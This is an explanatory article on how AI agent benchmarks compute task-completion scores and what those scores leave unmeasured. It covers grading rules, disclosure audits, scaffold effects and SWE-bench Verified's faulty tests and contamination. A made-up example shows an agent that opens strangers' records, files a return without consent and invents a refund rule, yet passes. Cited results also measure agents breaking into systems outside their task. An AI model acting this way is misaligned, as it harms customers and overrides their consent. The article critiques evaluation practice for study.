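# Evaluation metrics in AI agent benchmarks: task completion and what it leaves unmeasured

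## What an agent benchmark is and how its score is computed

An AI agent is a language model (a program like the one behind ChatGPT) that works on a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a database. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for deciding whether the agent completed each one. Researchers and AI companies use benchmarks to compare agents. The main result they report is usually the success rate, or task completion rate, which is the share of tasks the agent passes. The success rate doesn't show how many steps the agent took, how much it cost to run, which rules it broke or why it failed. How much these omissions matter depends partly on what counts as a pass, which differs between benchmarks even when they all report their scores as percentages.

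### One task, from instruction to verdict

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates two customer-service desks, one for an online shop and one for an airline. In one of the shop tasks, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she will choose whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts.

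A second language model, GPT-4 in the original experiments, plays Mei Davis, the simulated user. It receives a short description of who she is and what she wants, and writes her messages one at a time. The conversation varies a little with each attempt, but the description leaves only one correct outcome. The agent never sees the description, so it has to find out what she wants by talking to her.

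The agent gets fifteen tools and a written policy that sets out the shop's rules. Seven of the tools change the shop's database, for instance by filing a return. The other eight look things up, do calculations or transfer the customer to a human. The tools enforce some of the rules. For example, they return an error if the payment method isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules, such as the one that the customer must confirm a return before the agent files it, appear only in the policy, and nothing stops the agent from breaking them. The policy also allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei Davis cannot get both things she wants.

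An agent's scaffold consists of its instructions, its tools and the control code that passes messages back and forth. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent as a model plus its scaffold, which it calls a harness. A benchmark score always measures the model and scaffold together. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites, provides an early example. Its prompt told the agent to stop if it believed a task was impossible, and GPT-4 then gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks. Removing that instruction raised GPT-4's success rate on the same tasks from 11.70% to 14.41%.

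A run is one attempt at one task, and its trajectory is the ordered record of everything the agent saw, wrote and did during the run. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes a loop in which the system receives an observation, retrieves relevant stored information, proposes an action, checks it and executes it. The result feeds into the next round. In a good trajectory for Mei Davis, the agent finds her account, opens the order, compares prices, tells her the two sums ($54.04 for returning the bottle, $41.64 for the exchanges), gets her approval and files the return.

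When the simulated user signals that she has finished, the grader takes over. A grader can be a person, a program or another language model. Here it is a program, and it makes two checks. It compares the shop's database with a prepared copy in which the return of the bottle is the only change, and it searches the agent's messages for the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Each check gives 1 or 0, and the mark for the run is their product:

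$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

An agent that files the right return but forgets to mention the second sum gets zero.

### The success rate

With $N$ tasks and a mark $r_i$ of 0 or 1 for each, the success rate is the average mark:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

If researchers run every task $n$ times and the agent succeeds $c_i$ times on task $i$, they replace $r_i$ with $c_i/n$. Yao and colleagues also introduced a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the chance that the agent succeeds in all $k$ runs of a task.

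Even this simple average depends on how the tasks are weighted. GPT-4o, the best model Yao and colleagues tested, scored 61.2% on the shop tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks. They reported an overall average of 48.2%, which weights the two domains equally, although the shop has 115 tasks and the airline 50. Weighting every task equally, which is also valid, would have given 53.3%.

### What six benchmarks accept as a pass

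Six benchmarks published in 2023 and 2024 cover most of the ways to define a pass. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) grades software repairs by running tests on them. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) compares a short answer with the correct one. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) inspects the state of a computer after the agent has finished, and τ-bench does much the same with a database. WebArena checks both answers and states. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) includes eight environments, several of which have their own measure.

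| Benchmark | Described by | Size | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | Liu and colleagues | 1,091 test problems in 8 environments | Varies: task solved, game won, share of a puzzle guessed, and others |
| WebArena | Zhou and colleagues | 812 tasks from 241 templates | The answer matches a reference, or the website ends up with the right page or content |
| SWE-bench | Jimenez and colleagues | 2,294 GitHub issues | The code change applies cleanly and all tests for the issue pass |
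| GAIA | Mialon and colleagues | 466 questions | The answer equals the one correct answer, formatting aside |
| OSWorld | Xie and colleagues | 369 computer tasks | Files, settings or windows end up in the required state; fractions are possible |
| τ-bench | Yao and colleagues | 165 tasks (115 shop, 50 airline) | The final database equals the prepared one and the messages contain the required information |

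A SWE-bench task begins with a real bug report or feature request from one of twelve open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code as it stood before anyone fixed the problem, and must produce a patch, a file listing the lines to change. The grader then runs tests contributed by the programmer who originally solved the problem, which the agent hasn't seen. At least one of these tests failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it. The grader also runs a median of 51 further tests to check that the patch hasn't broken anything that used to work. A patch succeeds if it passes these tests, even if it looks nothing like the programmer's.

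The answer to a GAIA question is a fact that takes some research to find. One example starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts and, after several look-ups, ends with a surname and a number of minutes spent in space. The grader only has to compare two short strings. Most of the effort went into making sure each question had a single right answer. Two more annotators answered each question independently, and about a third of the questions needed repair or removal.

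Xie and colleagues wrote 134 evaluation functions for OSWorld, which means that many tasks share a function with few or no others. A script fetches the evidence, such as a saved spreadsheet or the browser's cookies, and a function tests it. The score can be a fraction if the agent completes part of the task, so an OSWorld average is not strictly the share of tasks completed. According to Anthropic figures reproduced by the software vendor Vellum, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 77.9% on a newer version, OSWorld 2.0, when partial passes count, and 41.7% when only full passes do.

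OSWorld also contains 30 impossible tasks, such as ones that ask for a feature that does not exist. An agent earns full marks on these by declaring failure. A program that declared every task impossible at the first step would score 30 out of 369, or 8.1%. Of the 26 combinations of model and input format that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024, 21 scored less than that. Because the benchmark gives credit for declaring failure, those early scores did not measure the share of computer work that agents could do.

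Exact matching can reject a correct answer because it is written differently from the reference answer. One WebArena task asks for a comparison of walking and driving times, and "2h58min" and "2 hours 58 minutes" are equally right. For such tasks, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether the agent's answer meant the same as the reference answer. A language model used this way is called an LLM judge. Other researchers give the judge much more to decide than whether two answers match. In the experiments of *Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents* (2025), a model receives the task description and a series of screenshots from the run, and decides whether the agent completed the task. Mialon and colleagues preferred to avoid judges altogether. They argued that a judge has to be more capable than the system it grades, so it cannot assess the newest models,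 and that it can have subtle biases, such as favouring whichever option comes first.

### How AgentBench adds up eight different measures

Liu and colleagues had to combine scores that have no common unit, a problem the other five groups mostly did not have. Their environments include a card game, where the natural measure is the win rate, and lateral thinking puzzles, where the agent asks yes-or-no questions to reconstruct a strange story and is scored by the share of plot points it recovers. A plain average would also have given more weight to web shopping, where models generally scored high, than to tasks on which most models scored almost nothing.

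Their solution was to divide each score by the average that all 27 tested models achieved in that environment, and then to take the mean over the eight environments. For a model $m$ with score $s_{m,j}$ in environment $j$, where the all-model average is $\bar{s}_j$:

$$\text{overall}(m) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}\frac{s_{m,j}}{\bar{s}_j}$$

A model that is exactly average on every task scores 1. GPT-4, the best model in the 2023 comparison, scored 4.01, and the table shows the results behind that score.

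| Environment | Measure | Test problems | All-model average | GPT-4's score | Contribution to 4.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Success rate | 144 | 10.8 | 42.4 | 0.49 |
| Database | Success rate | 300 | 13.0 | 32.0 | 0.31 |
| Knowledge graph | F1 (overlap with the right answers) | 150 | 13.9 | 58.8 | 0.53 |
| Card game | Win rate | 20 | 12.0 | 74.5 | 0.78 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | Share of plot recovered | 50 | 3.5 | 16.6 | 0.59 |
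| Household tasks | Success rate | 50 | 13.0 | 78.0 | 0.75 |
| Web shopping | Reward for the purchase | 200 | 30.7 | 61.1 | 0.25 |
| Web browsing | Share of single steps right | 177 | 11.6 | 29.0 | 0.31 |

GPT-4's score of 16.6 on the puzzles adds more than twice as much to its overall score as its 61.1 in web shopping. A percentage point on the puzzles counts about nine times as much as a point in shopping, because 30.7 divided by 3.5 is roughly 8.8. There are only 50 puzzles but 200 shopping tasks, so solving one more puzzle in full raises the overall score about 35 times as much as making one more perfect purchase. An agent with 100 in every environment would have an overall score of about 10.1, and over a third of that would come from the puzzles.

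The weights also change how models rank. By plain average, the small open model openchat-13b (11.9) ranks above the much larger llama-2-70b (9.8), but in the weighted score llama-2-70b leads, 0.78 to 0.70. It is hard to say which order is right, since a plain average also has weights, all equal to one. AgentBench is distinctive in that its weights depend on which models were tested together. Liu and colleagues fixed the weights so that later scores would stay comparable, but as a result the balance between puzzles and shopping still reflects how 27 models scored on them in 2023.

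### Which of these benchmarks are still in use

In 2023 the best model in the SWE-bench paper resolved 1.96% of the issues. In June 2026 the trade publication R&D World (2026) listed a score of 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on SWE-bench Verified, which is a different task set. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team made the Verified version because some of the original tests were overly specific and some problem descriptions were too vague, according to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024). A survey by Guo and colleagues, also from June 2026, counts SWE-bench among the benchmarks with significant headroom, which is hard to reconcile with a score in the mid-nineties on its best-known version. The R&D World table has no SWE-bench Verified score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but it does have scores for both companies' models on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version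 of OSWorld.

Researchers still use the other designs too, often in altered form. *SkillWeaver* (2025) uses all of WebArena, while *WebATLAS* (2025) uses WebArena-Lite, a quality-controlled subset of 165 tasks. *WebATLAS* justifies the smaller set partly by arguing that many of the original tasks are impossible, since humans completed only 78% of them. That inference is shaky because Zhou and colleagues traced half of the human failures to misread instructions and incomplete work. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tests 14 models on 165 public GAIA questions. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), in a later revision, uses 27 GAIA questions to study how an OpenAI model from March 2026 varies between runs on the same question.

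τ-bench has a direct successor. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, which adds a telecom domain where the simulated user can operate tools too, as a caller to technical support might. *T1-Bench* (2026) has a similar design, with a simulated customer and domain policies. AgentBench's overall score has aged worst of the six, since it measures distance from the average model of 2023.

### Why completion became the main score

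Checking a result takes little work once the benchmark exists. Jimenez and colleagues treat easy verification as a condition of good design, along with tasks that are too hard for current models. Building the tasks takes much more work. OSWorld took nine computer science students about 1,800 hours, including some two hours for each evaluation script, and a GAIA question took annotators around two hours. Yao and colleagues describe this as a trade of slow, careful annotation for fast evaluation afterwards. *SkillWeaver* gives WebArena's "reliable automatic evaluation" as a reason for choosing that benchmark.

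A completion score is also hard to dispute. Several earlier benchmarks graded the path instead, comparing the agent's sequence of actions with a reference sequence and marking down any departure from it. Both Zhou and colleagues and Xie and colleagues objected that most tasks have many good solutions, so this method penalized agents for correct solutions that differed from the reference. Grading the outcome fixed that. The main complaint about completion scores is now that they ignore how an agent reached its result, but ignoring this began as a reasonable way to make grading fair. Anyone who proposes grading the path again has to explain how they will avoid penalizing valid alternatives.

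Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that GAIA does not evaluate the steps that lead to an answer. They explain that different paths can be correct, that they had no simple way to grade those paths, and that they prioritized ease of use. They left human or model-based grading of the steps to future work.

Finally, a single number per agent produces a ranking, which is what most readers of a benchmark want. Two numbers may not produce a ranking if one agent completes more tasks and the other costs less. Xu sensibly recommends reporting cost, delay, completeness of the trajectory, robustness and safety violations alongside the success rate, but none of these additions ranks the agents by itself.

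### Two runs with the same mark

Suppose, in a made-up task scored by τ-bench's method, that a customer wants to return a lamp and to know how much money will come back. The policy tells the agent to identify the customer by email address, to open no one else's records and to get a yes before changing anything. One agent does this:

1. It asks for the customer's email address and finds the account.
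2. It opens the order with the lamp.
3. It tells the customer that $38.20 will go back to the original card, and asks whether to proceed.
4. After the customer agrees, it files the return.

Another agent does this:

1. It searches by name and opens the accounts of two strangers before it finds the right one.
2. It looks up the full product list four times and gets the same list each time.
3. It tries to file the return with a wrong item number, and gets an error, three times over.
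4. It opens the order, finds the right number and files the return without asking.
5. It tells the customer that $38.20 is on its way, and adds an invented rule about how long refunds take.

Lookups and failed attempts don't change the database, so both runs end with the same database, in which one lamp is being returned. The messages in both runs also contain "38.20". The grader therefore scores each run 1 × 1 = 1, and each run adds the same amount to its agent's success rate.

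Yao and colleagues note that a passing mark may be "necessary but not sufficient", such as when an agent issues a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. They defended the scoring rule as fast to compute and already hard enough for the models of the day. That was fair in 2024, because when the best agent fails half the tasks, the failures alone separate good agents from bad ones. The defence weakens as agents improve, because once most runs pass, much of the remaining difference between two agents lies in how they passed.

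An experiment by Yao and colleagues suggests that an agent's score can depend little on whether it has been given the rules. They deleted the policy from the agent's instructions and ran the tasks again. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, where the rules are intricate, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks. They attribute the small drop to the shop rules being close to common sense, which is probably most of the explanation. But a grader that checks only the final database and a few strings would also miss many of the violations that an uninformed agent commits, and the success rate cannot separate the two explanations.

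Newer benchmarks are designed to distinguish between the lamp runs. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) presents TAE-Bench, a set of 191 long tasks, each with a human-made map of the evidence that an agent may legitimately need. A tool call earns credit if it obtains some of that evidence or is a step toward obtaining it. Repeated look-ups of the same product list should score poorly under this rule. A count of useful calls would not catch the return filed without permission, because that call did exactly what the task required.

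## What benchmark papers report and what they omit

Grading only the end result would do less harm if researchers also published facts the score omits, such as what the runs cost and why the failed ones failed. Three audits from 2025 and 2026 checked how often researchers do this, and all three found large gaps. The audits also contain mistakes, and correcting them changes some of the most quotable numbers.

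### How fully papers describe their own runs

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, asked whether a reader with only a paper and its public code could work out what the researchers had run. They scored twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents: SWE-bench, OSWorld, GAIA, AgentBench, WebArena, VisualWebArena and Mind2Web (all three web tasks), and MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions). The other four are older static benchmarks, where a model only answers questions: HumanEval and MBPP (short programming problems), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams).

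Each paper could earn 0, 0.5 or 1 on five fields:

- **Benchmark identity:** the version of the benchmark, the subset of tasks and the version of the grader.
- **Scaffold:** its name and version, the instructions, the tools, the rule for stopping and the software environment.
- **Inference settings:** the model, how it chose its output, the number of attempts per task and the date.
- **Cost:** tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), dollars or time.
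- **Failure breakdown:** a count of failures by cause, tied to particular tasks.

A paper's score is the plain average of the fields that apply to it. Static benchmarks have no scaffold, so they have four.

| Field | Average of 8 agent papers | Average of 4 static papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold | 0.44 | n/a |
| Inference settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
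| Failure breakdown | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

No agent paper got full marks for its scaffold, mainly because none specified the exact software environment. Researchers usually distribute that environment as a Docker image, a packaged copy of an operating system and its programs. Some papers gave the image's tag, a label that its owner can later attach to a different image. None of the eight gave the digest, a code computed from the image's contents that always refers to the same image.

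SWE-bench scored 0.20, level with GAIA at the bottom. The auditor arrived at that as follows:

1. Benchmark identity, 0.5. Jimenez and colleagues give the number of tasks and the rule for passing, but no version number for the tasks or the grader.
2. Scaffold, 0. They prompted the models directly, so they had no tools or stopping rule to describe. Moghadasi and Ghaderi concede that "not applicable" would also have been a reasonable mark.
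3. Inference settings, 0.5. They state that every model used greedy decoding (always picking the likeliest next token) and wrote one patch per task. They don't name the software that ran their open model, or the date.
4. Cost, 0. They report the computing time for training their own model, but not for running the benchmark.
5. Failure breakdown, 0. They describe typical weaknesses, such as short and simple edits, without counting them.

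Two of these marks are hard to reconcile with others in the audit. AgentBench got 1 for inference settings on much the same evidence (greedy decoding and a single attempt per task), although the paper also omits the software that ran its open models. MBPP got 1 for cost because it reported its training compute, but SWE-bench got no credit for reporting its own.

The audit's most striking result, that all eight agent papers scored zero for cost, is wrong. The auditor couldn't get a readable web version of the MLE-bench paper and scored it from the abstract and the code repository. In full, *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reports that one pass through all 75 competitions takes 1,800 hours of GPU time, and that the best agent used 127.5 million input tokens and 15.0 million output tokens per pass. Token counts alone qualify as full disclosure under the audit's written rules,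 so the paper should have scored 1. Running time also qualifies, and the repository's leaderboard has a column for it. The paper also reports how many runs ended without a valid submission, which is at least a partial breakdown of failures. The auditor scored OSWorld from its abstract and repository too, so OSWorld's zeros are also weak evidence.

Correcting the cost mark for MLE-bench raises the agent papers' average on cost to 0.125 and their overall average from 0.38 to 0.40. If SWE-bench also gets 1 for inference settings and MBPP gets 0 for cost, the overall averages become 0.41 for the agent papers and 0.59 for the static papers. The agent papers still disclose less, but the gap is about a third smaller than before these changes, and the comparison includes only four static papers.

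The audit's text and table also disagree in places. The text gives all eight agent papers 0.5 on benchmark identity, but the table and the detailed notes give AgentBench 1. According to the text, the scaffold field pulls the agent average down, but the average would be 0.36 without it, so scoring agent papers on an extra field can't explain the gap.

A single auditor did all the scoring in one pass, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a second auditor could legitimately change two or three marks. That would barely affect the averages, since half a point in one field shifts the agent average by about 0.01, but a single changed mark could refute a claim of the form "none of the eight".

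The eight agent papers date from 2023 and 2024, and some newer ones do report cost. *OSUniverse* (2025) lists token use, dollar cost and running time for the agents it tests, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) records time and cost alongside performance. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) reports that a 300-task evaluation cost from $166 to about $800, depending on the agent. Nobody seems to have repeated the audit on newer papers, so it is hard to say whether these three are typical.

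### Which kinds of behaviour benchmarks measure

A paper can describe its runs in full and still measure only completion. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) rates 15 benchmarks on six axes, each covering a kind of behaviour. A benchmark gets 2 (strong) if it directly scores or labels that behaviour, 1 (partial) if its tasks only call for it, and 0 otherwise. The counts below come from the paper's full table of ratings.

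| Axis | What it covers | Strong | Partial | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool execution | Using tools correctly | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Security | Resisting malicious content in tools and documents | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Trajectory diagnosis | Where and how a run went wrong | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| Control decisions | When to act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm or recover | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Memory and state | Keeping track of earlier information | 1 | 10 | 4 |
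| Efficiency | Steps, cost and delay | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Only AgentRx, ATBench and AgentProcessBench have strong ratings for trajectory diagnosis. All three are collections of labeled, recorded runs that researchers built specifically to study what goes wrong. The other twelve benchmarks got partial ratings at most.

The zero for efficiency leaves out OSWorld-Human, although Mazaheri and Mazaheri name it as one of their fifteen benchmarks. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) worked out the fewest steps a person would need for each OSWorld task and devised a score that penalizes agents for taking more. By the audit's own rule, that deserves a 2. But the ratings table covers a different fifteen benchmarks from the list in the text, with MCPSecBench, MCPTox and ATBench in place of OSWorld-Human, WebVoyager and Ask-or-Assume?. A separate reference table in Mazaheri and Mazaheri's paper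 gives efficiency as OSWorld-Human's primary axis. For the fifteen benchmarks listed in the text, the count for efficiency should therefore be at least one.

The swap also affects the other counts, because MCPSecBench, MCPTox and ATBench are all rated strong on both tool execution and security. Of the twelve benchmarks that appear in both lists, six are strong on tool execution, two on trajectory diagnosis and one on security. Efficiency is rare in any version of the list, but the exact counts depend as much on which benchmarks were chosen as on the field.

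Some ratings are debatable too. τ-bench gets a 2 for control decisions, which include knowing when to ask a customer for confirmation. But an agent that never asks can still pass, like the one that returned the lamp without permission. The tasks call for good control decisions but don't score them, which fits the audit's definition of a 1. Mazaheri and Mazaheri describe the ratings as judgments open to revision and did not have independent annotators repeat them.

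Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, took a much larger sample, which included industry white papers. They screened 138 papers from January 2023 to April 2025 and kept 84 that evaluated an agent. For each paper, they recorded whether it contained at least one measure of each of four types:

- Technical measures, such as success rate, delay or token count: 83% of papers.
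- Safety and governance measures, such as robustness, compliance or an analysis of failure rates: 53%.
- Human-centred measures, such as users' trust or how well the agent fits into their work: 30%.
- Economic measures, such as cost savings or return on investment: 30%.

Meimandi and colleagues found that only 15% of the papers they reviewed used both technical and human-centred measures, and 5% examined changes over time. They conclude that industry claims about productivity gains from agents are premature.

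Their numbers support the view that technical measures dominate, but they don't show how many papers rely on completion alone, because the "technical" category combines success rate with delay and token use. If 30% of papers have a human-centred measure and 15% have both kinds, then half of the papers with a human-centred measure report no technical one. That suggests two separate literatures, one testing agents on tasks and the other asking people what it is like to work with them.

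The overall shares don't match the breakdown by type of paper. Technical measures appear in 96% of the academic papers and 87% of the industry ones, so their overall share can't be 83%. Human-centred measures appear in 34% and 57%, so their overall share can't be 30%. The percentages may have different denominators, since a chart in the appendix covers all 138 screened papers. Until the discrepancy is explained, it is safest to treat the overall shares as approximate.

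### Why two scores for the same model disagree

Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit because a paper and a blog post gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model from the same provider. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code but couldn't decide which score to cite. One score came from the official scaffold and the other from a custom one. The maintainers had since changed the official scaffold's version label, so it wasn't clear which version had produced the first score. Moghadasi and Ghaderi don't name either report, so nobody else can investigate the case.

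A ten-point difference in score is large on most leaderboards. On the GAIA leaderboard in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, for example, the top seven of 23 entries are within nine points of each other.

That project also checked how often earlier researchers had made like-for-like comparisons. Before running nine models on nine benchmarks, its team collected published results for the same models. Only two of the benchmarks, GAIA and SWE-bench Verified judging by the appendix, had results for four or more of those models with the same scaffold. This count is slightly unfair, because the project itself runs the official leaderboard for two of the other seven and lists no earlier results for them. Still, for most of the benchmarks, a reader who wanted to compare four models had to do so across different setups. Every published result the project found for SciCode, a set of scientific programming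 tasks, had "None specified" in the scaffold column.

#### Changed scaffolds

Changing the scaffold can move a score by far more than ten points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet at its high reasoning setting answered 64.2% of the GAIA questions with the project's own general-purpose scaffold, but 35.8% with Hugging Face's Open Deep Research scaffold. OpenAI's o4-mini, also at its high setting, scored about the same with both (54.5% and 55.8%), so the choice of scaffold changed which model ranked higher.

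Chan and colleagues found an even larger relative effect on MLE-bench. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, a scaffold designed for such competitions, compared with 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds. This was partly because AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its entry until time ran out, while the other two often stopped early, sometimes within minutes.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much this matters for rankings, using 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the relevant variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. For a benchmark with $n_t$ tasks and $n_s$ scaffolds:

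$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{M}}{\sigma^2_{M} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MT}}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MS}}{n_s} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n_t\,n_s}}$$

$\sigma^2_{M}$ is the variation between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. $\sigma^2_{MT}$ is the variation that arises because some models suit some tasks better than others, $\sigma^2_{MS}$ is the equivalent variation for scaffolds, and $\sigma^2_{e}$ is the remaining variation. Adding tasks shrinks every unwanted term except $\sigma^2_{MS}/n_s$, which shrinks only if researchers try more scaffolds. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097 with the scaffolds in the data.

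Rankings of complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, were very reliable (0.935 to 0.994). The reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, depending on the benchmark. Agreement between two scaffolds on the order of the models varied just as widely, from 0.151 to 0.852. The nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had only two or three scaffolds each, so the estimates for any one benchmark are uncertain. Even so, the results plausibly show that an agent leaderboard is good evidence about which product to use but often poor evidence about which model is better.

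In the extreme case, the scaffold determines the important decisions and the model hardly matters. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes such a setup, in which seven different models submitted byte-for-byte identical output. Scaffolds affect safety results too. In preliminary OpenAI experiments cited in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), the measured tendency of agents to break into systems outside their task could fall more than 100-fold when a research setup was replaced with the scaffold and instructions that OpenAI uses in production. That figure comes from one evaluation.

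#### Undeclared subsets

Moghadasi and Ghaderi estimate that a full run of SWE-bench, WebArena or OSWorld costs thousands of dollars per model, so researchers often run only some of the tasks. This is harmless if they disclose it. *MAGIS* (2024), a system in which several agents repair software together, used the same quarter of SWE-bench on which Jimenez and colleagues had tested GPT-4, so readers can compare the two directly.

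Readers can misjudge a score if researchers don't say which subset of tasks they used. The chosen tasks may be easier than the rest. Jimenez and colleagues, for instance, picked the 300 tasks in their official SWE-bench Lite subset partly for being more self-contained, so a Lite score presented as a full-set score would probably be too high. Scores on small subsets also vary more by chance. If an agent succeeds about half the time, the standard error of its score is roughly 2 points with 500 randomly chosen tasks and 7 points with 50. A ten-point gap between two reports would therefore be surprising if each used 500 tasks, but not if each used 50.

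How often this happens is unknown. Moghadasi and Ghaderi list it as a recurring problem, but they don't count the cases or identify any.

#### Unpinned graders

Graders are usually programs that change over time, so if a paper doesn't identify the grader's version, readers can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better agent or a more lenient grader. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) regraded saved agent outputs under different rules, so any change in the score had to come from the rules. On MLE-bench, the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of a pass and 13.3% under another. On τ-bench, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped ranks when the grader changed.

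Some of these rules concern runs that don't finish properly. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, passes 60, fails 30 and crashes on 10 because a server goes down. Its success rate is 60% if the researchers count crashes as failures, and 67% if they drop them. Either choice is defensible, but readers need to know which one the researchers made. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models, and found that none reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the main score. Most dropped such runs without showing how many.

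Careful documentation by a benchmark's creators doesn't prevent later users from reporting different scores for the same model. Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave MMLU full marks for benchmark identity, yet the language model LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 on it with one group's evaluation code and 48.8 with another's, because the two programs worded the prompts and extracted the answers differently. The disagreement arose between two later reports, over choices the original paper couldn't settle. Missing such choices is the main weakness of auditing only the papers that introduce benchmarks.

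#### Models that change under the same name

Results reported under the same model name may come from different models. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team found that some providers replace a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without notice and keep the same name. Services that resell access to many models can also supply differently compressed versions under one name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask papers to give the date of their runs so that readers can check them against any changes the provider has announced.

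#### What better records could settle

Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose that researchers publish a small file of settings with every score, which the scaffold could write automatically. Such a file would have shown at once which scaffolds were used for the two SWE-bench Verified results, but not how many of the ten points the scaffolds accounted for. Masters and colleagues want researchers to publish the complete record of every run as well, so that others can apply a new grader to old runs without paying to repeat them. That would resolve most disputes about grading. Disputes about scaffolds would still require new runs, because a model takes different steps in a different scaffold, and someone has to pay to test each model in each scaffold.

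## SWE-bench Verified: what a passing test shows about the work

Good records show readers how researchers produced a score, but not whether the grader's verdicts were correct or how much a correct verdict is worth. SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task version of SWE-bench that OpenAI released in 2024, is the best place to study both problems because engineers have since re-examined its tests and software maintainers have reviewed some of the code that passed them.

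### From bug report to verdict

One task concerns pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of the classes in Python code. A user complained that it ignores type hints, the notes that declare what kind of value a variable holds. For code containing `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. As in every SWE-bench task, the agent submits a patch without seeing the tests and succeeds only if every test passes.

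OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example of a task whose hidden tests reject valid solutions. The tests begin by importing a function called `get_annotation`. The original fix added a function with that name, but the issue description doesn't mention it. If an agent solves the problem without a function of that name, the import fails before the first test runs, and the grader records a failure.

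Graders also make the opposite mistake and accept faulty code when the tests miss a bug. Better tests can correct both kinds of mistake, but even then, a pass would show only that the code does what the tests check. Finding out whether the software's maintainers would want the code takes a different kind of measurement.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting the score

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified by having three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keeping 500 that seemed sound. By early 2026 progress on it had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

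Its researchers took the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which is 82 problems:

- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** require details that the description doesn't mention, such as the name `get_annotation`.
- **Wide tests (18.8%)** check for features that the description doesn't ask for. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original fix dealt with three separate bugs. The description covers one of them, and the tests cover all three.
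- **Other faults (5.1%)** fit neither group.

OpenAI picked these problems because a strong model struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4% of the total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier been confident that the error rate was between 5% and 10%. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

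OpenAI's other reason for giving up the benchmark was contamination: models had been trained on the problems or their solutions. The problems come from public code that many companies use for training. To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both when given only a problem's ID. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model had been trained on.

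Contamination does the most damage where the tests are faulty, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the names that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the web framework, added such a parameter around version 4.1.

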